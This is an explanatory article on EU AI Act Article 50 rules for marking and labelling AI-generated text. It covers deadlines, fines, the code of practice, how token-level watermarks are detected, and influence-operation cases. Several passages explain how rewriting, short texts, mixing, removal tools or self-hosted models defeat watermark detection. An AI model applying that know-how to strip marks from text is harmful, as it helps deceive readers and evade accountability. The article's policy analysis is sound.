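| Disclose generated text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, for systems new to the market | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, for systems already on the market by then | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Make watermark detectors work together | Providers that signed the code of practice | 2 February 2027 |

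The third row results from a late postponement. According to the law firm Cobalt, the regulation that amended the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply. It gave providers of existing systems four more months to mark their output. That period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Publishers had no extension, so both duties now apply in full.

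Publishers do not have to label articles they published before 2 August. But an article that a model wrote in July needs a label if it was published in September without review.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts is the maximum. A content business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €60,000.

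The European Commission's interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but left formal adoption until translations into every official language were ready.

### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice explains how to carry out these duties. Six independent experts led the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign it must show that their own measures are adequate.

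By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission. The 103 signatories of the section for providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the Act applies to them too if they offer their systems in the EU.

According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code usually requires providers to use at least two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information stored with a file). Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, so comments generated in batches for influence operations need not carry a mark.

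Providers must also offer a detector, normally for free. From February 2027, their watermark detectors must work together, for instance through a shared tool, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn. However, the law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts less reliable tools, such as those that detect watermarks in plain text, to specialists. Anthropic also limits its detector to certain users, though it plans to expand access. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check whether an article was generated, even though the duty exists partly for them. The code does guarantee journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers free access to detection tools.

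The code offers publishers three optional EU icons. In user tests, icons that included a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand. A publisher that relies on the exception for human review must identify the person responsible and document its procedures, but need not record the review of each article. This saves newsrooms work but makes the exception hard to enforce, because an authority can check that a review procedure exists but can't tell whether anybody followed it for a particular article.

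The rule also affects text outside Europe, because Anthropic applies its marks worldwide to models launched in the EU after 2 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The copyright research centre CREATe compares the EU rule with a "very similar" California law that took effect on the same day. But the marking duties in California's law, as enacted in 2024, cover images, video and audio, not text.

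### How a text watermark works

A model often has several plausible choices for the next token. As Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains, a watermark influences these choices in a way that software can detect later. One well-known method repeats three steps for every token:

1. The software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to select a favoured set of tokens. The set contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, for example a quarter, and looks random to anyone without the key.
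2. It slightly raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens and lowers the others to compensate.
3. It samples a token as usual and adds it to the text. This token then determines the favoured set for the next position.

Suppose that "started" and "began" each have a probability of 0.4 after "The warehouse fire". If "began" is in the favoured set, the software might raise its probability to 0.5. A reader would not notice, since both words fit, but over hundreds of tokens the favoured ones appear more often than chance would explain.

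A detector with the key can work out the favoured set at every position and count how many tokens belong to it. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favoured tokens and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation.

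Without a watermark, a 200-token text with γ = 0.25 would have about 50 tokens in the favoured set, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, the surplus is 40 and z is about 6.5. If each token in an unmarked text independently has a one-in-four chance of being favoured, fewer than one such text in a billion would reach 90.

Anthropic has not published its method for watermarking Claude's text, so the watermark may work differently. The company has disclosed that it adds no hidden characters and does not identify a user or conversation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Investigators therefore could not use the watermark to find out which account had produced a piece of propaganda.

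Some critics argue that any interference with a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the 200-token threshold accounts for this. Anthropic also says that its watermark has no practical effect on quality.

### Short, mixed and rewritten text

Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. If 9 of 20 tokens are in the favoured set, their share is 45%, the same as in the longer example, but z is only about 2.1. About 4% of unmarked texts of this length would score at least as high, so a detector that flagged them all would wrongly label about 40 of every 1,000 human-written posts as machine-generated.

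Mixing in other text has a similar effect. If somebody pastes the 200 marked tokens into a human-written article, making 2,000 tokens in all, the detector should count about 540 favoured tokens, compared with 500 expected by chance, so z is again about 2.1. The detector could check shorter passages separately, but each additional check increases the chance of a false alarm.

Rewriting removes the pattern more directly. If an editor replaces half of the 200 tokens, and the new ones are favoured only by chance, the expected count falls from 90 to 70 and z falls to about 3.3. Both would probably fall further in practice, because each new token also changes the favoured set at the next position. According to CREATe, a developer has already released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text.

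Watermarking software also needs several plausible tokens to choose from. When a model reproduces a page of a novel from its training data, the software can hardly favour another token without changing the quotation.

Influence operations, however, can avoid detection more simply by using models without watermarks. The software adds the watermark during sampling, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer, as the network behind DC Weekly probably does, can skip that step. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not a model's parameters by themselves. Whoever turns the parameters into a working system takes on the provider's duty, so in this case the rule would rely on the propagandists to add the watermark.

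### Detectors and false accusations

Other detectors look for patterns typical of generated writing, so they do not need a watermark. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that such forensic methods are not yet considered reliable enough. Their accuracy depends greatly on the text. Pangram, for example, caught nearly all the prompted passages in the Chakrabarty experiment but hardly any of the fine-tuned ones.

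If a detector wrongly flags 4% of human-written texts, as Graphite's does, the share of flagged texts that are human-written depends on how many of the texts checked are generated. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 are generated, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4% of the 900 human-written articles, or 36, so about 29% of the flagged articles are human-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 are generated and the detector catches 18, it also flags about 39 human-written articles, which make up just over two thirds of those flagged.

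An accusation of using AI can harm an author, as the withdrawal of *Shy Girl* showed. Editors will do less harm if they respond to a detector's score by asking the author for notes and drafts instead of treating the score as conclusive.

Even when a mark is detected correctly, it can lead to a false accusation. Anthropic warns that a text written by a person may carry Claude's mark because Claude proofread or translated it. A journalist who writes in a second language and has Claude correct the grammar could appear to have generated the whole article. The Act does not require a mark in this case, but it allows Anthropic to add one.

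### A newspaper, a content site and a covert operation

Suppose a reporter at a newspaper in the EU asks a chatbot to draft an article about the warehouse fire. An editor calls the fire service, corrects the death toll from twelve to nine and approves the article, and the newspaper's publisher is legally responsible for it. The newspaper does not have to label the article, but it would have had to if the editor had only corrected the spelling. If the draft came from a system that complies with Article 50, the article may still contain a detectable watermark, so a detector could flag it even though publishing it without a label is legal.

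A site that automatically publishes generated articles about EU policy has to label every one. The Commission uses a nearly identical case as an example of publication without sufficient review. LKM Company, the French agency behind about 70 invented news sites, would now have the same duty. Its customers might not, because in the Commission's view a company that commissions work from an advertising agency, without controlling how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer.

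The rule also applies to a covert operation abroad if its operators expect people in the EU to read the generated text. The Russian-linked network behind DC Weekly would therefore have to label the unreviewed political articles on its French site. The exception requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, which the site's invented journalists cannot do. But operators who hide their identity and location have no reason to add a label that could expose them, and an EU authority would have to find them and collect a fine in Russia. The law gives authorities grounds to act against such a site but is unlikely to change what it publishes.

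Some covert propaganda may not break the rule. For example, the Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to polish their articles. If it only corrected the English, the changes may count as standard editing, which needs no mark. If an editor then checked the facts and the outlet accepted responsibility, the article might need no label either. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI's part in a text, but not of who is behind it. It also doesn't cover text that people wrote, such as the articles that the International Burke Institute copied from other publications.

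### Four points of intervention

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes four stages at which somebody could interfere with an influence operation that uses language models: when developers build the models, when operators get access to them, when operators distribute the content, and when readers form beliefs. The researchers do not expect any single measure to solve the problem.

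Article 50 has little effect on how models are built, because it does not limit what they can write. It does not restrict access to them either, so a propagandist with a ChatGPT account can still generate articles, although OpenAI may close the account under its own rules.

A watermark could be most useful when text is being distributed. A social network could check long posts for marks before recommending them, and an editor could check an article from an unknown writer. If the editors of the Middle East Monitor had found the same model's mark in articles by four supposedly unrelated authors, they might have asked more questions. The mark would not have proved that the authors were invented, since real journalists use ChatGPT too.

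Article 50 does not require social networks to carry out such checks on other people's posts. The Commission does not regard a platform that only hosts posts as a deployer, though it encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the Commission expects watermarks to help with this.

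### Labels and beliefs

Labels act at the last of the four stages, and experiments have produced mixed results on whether they change readers' beliefs or only their trust. A label on policy articles mainly made them seem less accurate, while a label on Chu and Liu's stories also made readers less likely to adopt the beliefs the stories conveyed.

The kind of text may explain part of this difference. A reader can find an argument about taxes convincing without caring who wrote it, but a story about an illness depends more on the feeling that somebody has lived through it, which a label could weaken. If so, labels would be most effective against invented testimony, which is also the text least likely to be labelled.

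Uuk also cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI generated it. Lower engagement could reduce an article's reach, but those who still read it may believe it just as much. Both label experiments took place before the EU finalised its icons, so they cannot show how well the icons work on news sites.

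A label shows how a text was produced, but readers may wrongly treat it as a sign of how accurate the text is. Suppose a site publishes a generated article without review and gives the correct death toll of nine, while a careless reporter writes that twelve people died. Only the correct article needs a label. If the label lowers trust, some readers will doubt the right figure and accept the wrong one. Labels could also make unlabelled articles seem more trustworthy. Once honest publishers routinely label their generated text, readers may assume that anything without a label is human-written, which would help a covert site that ignores the rule.
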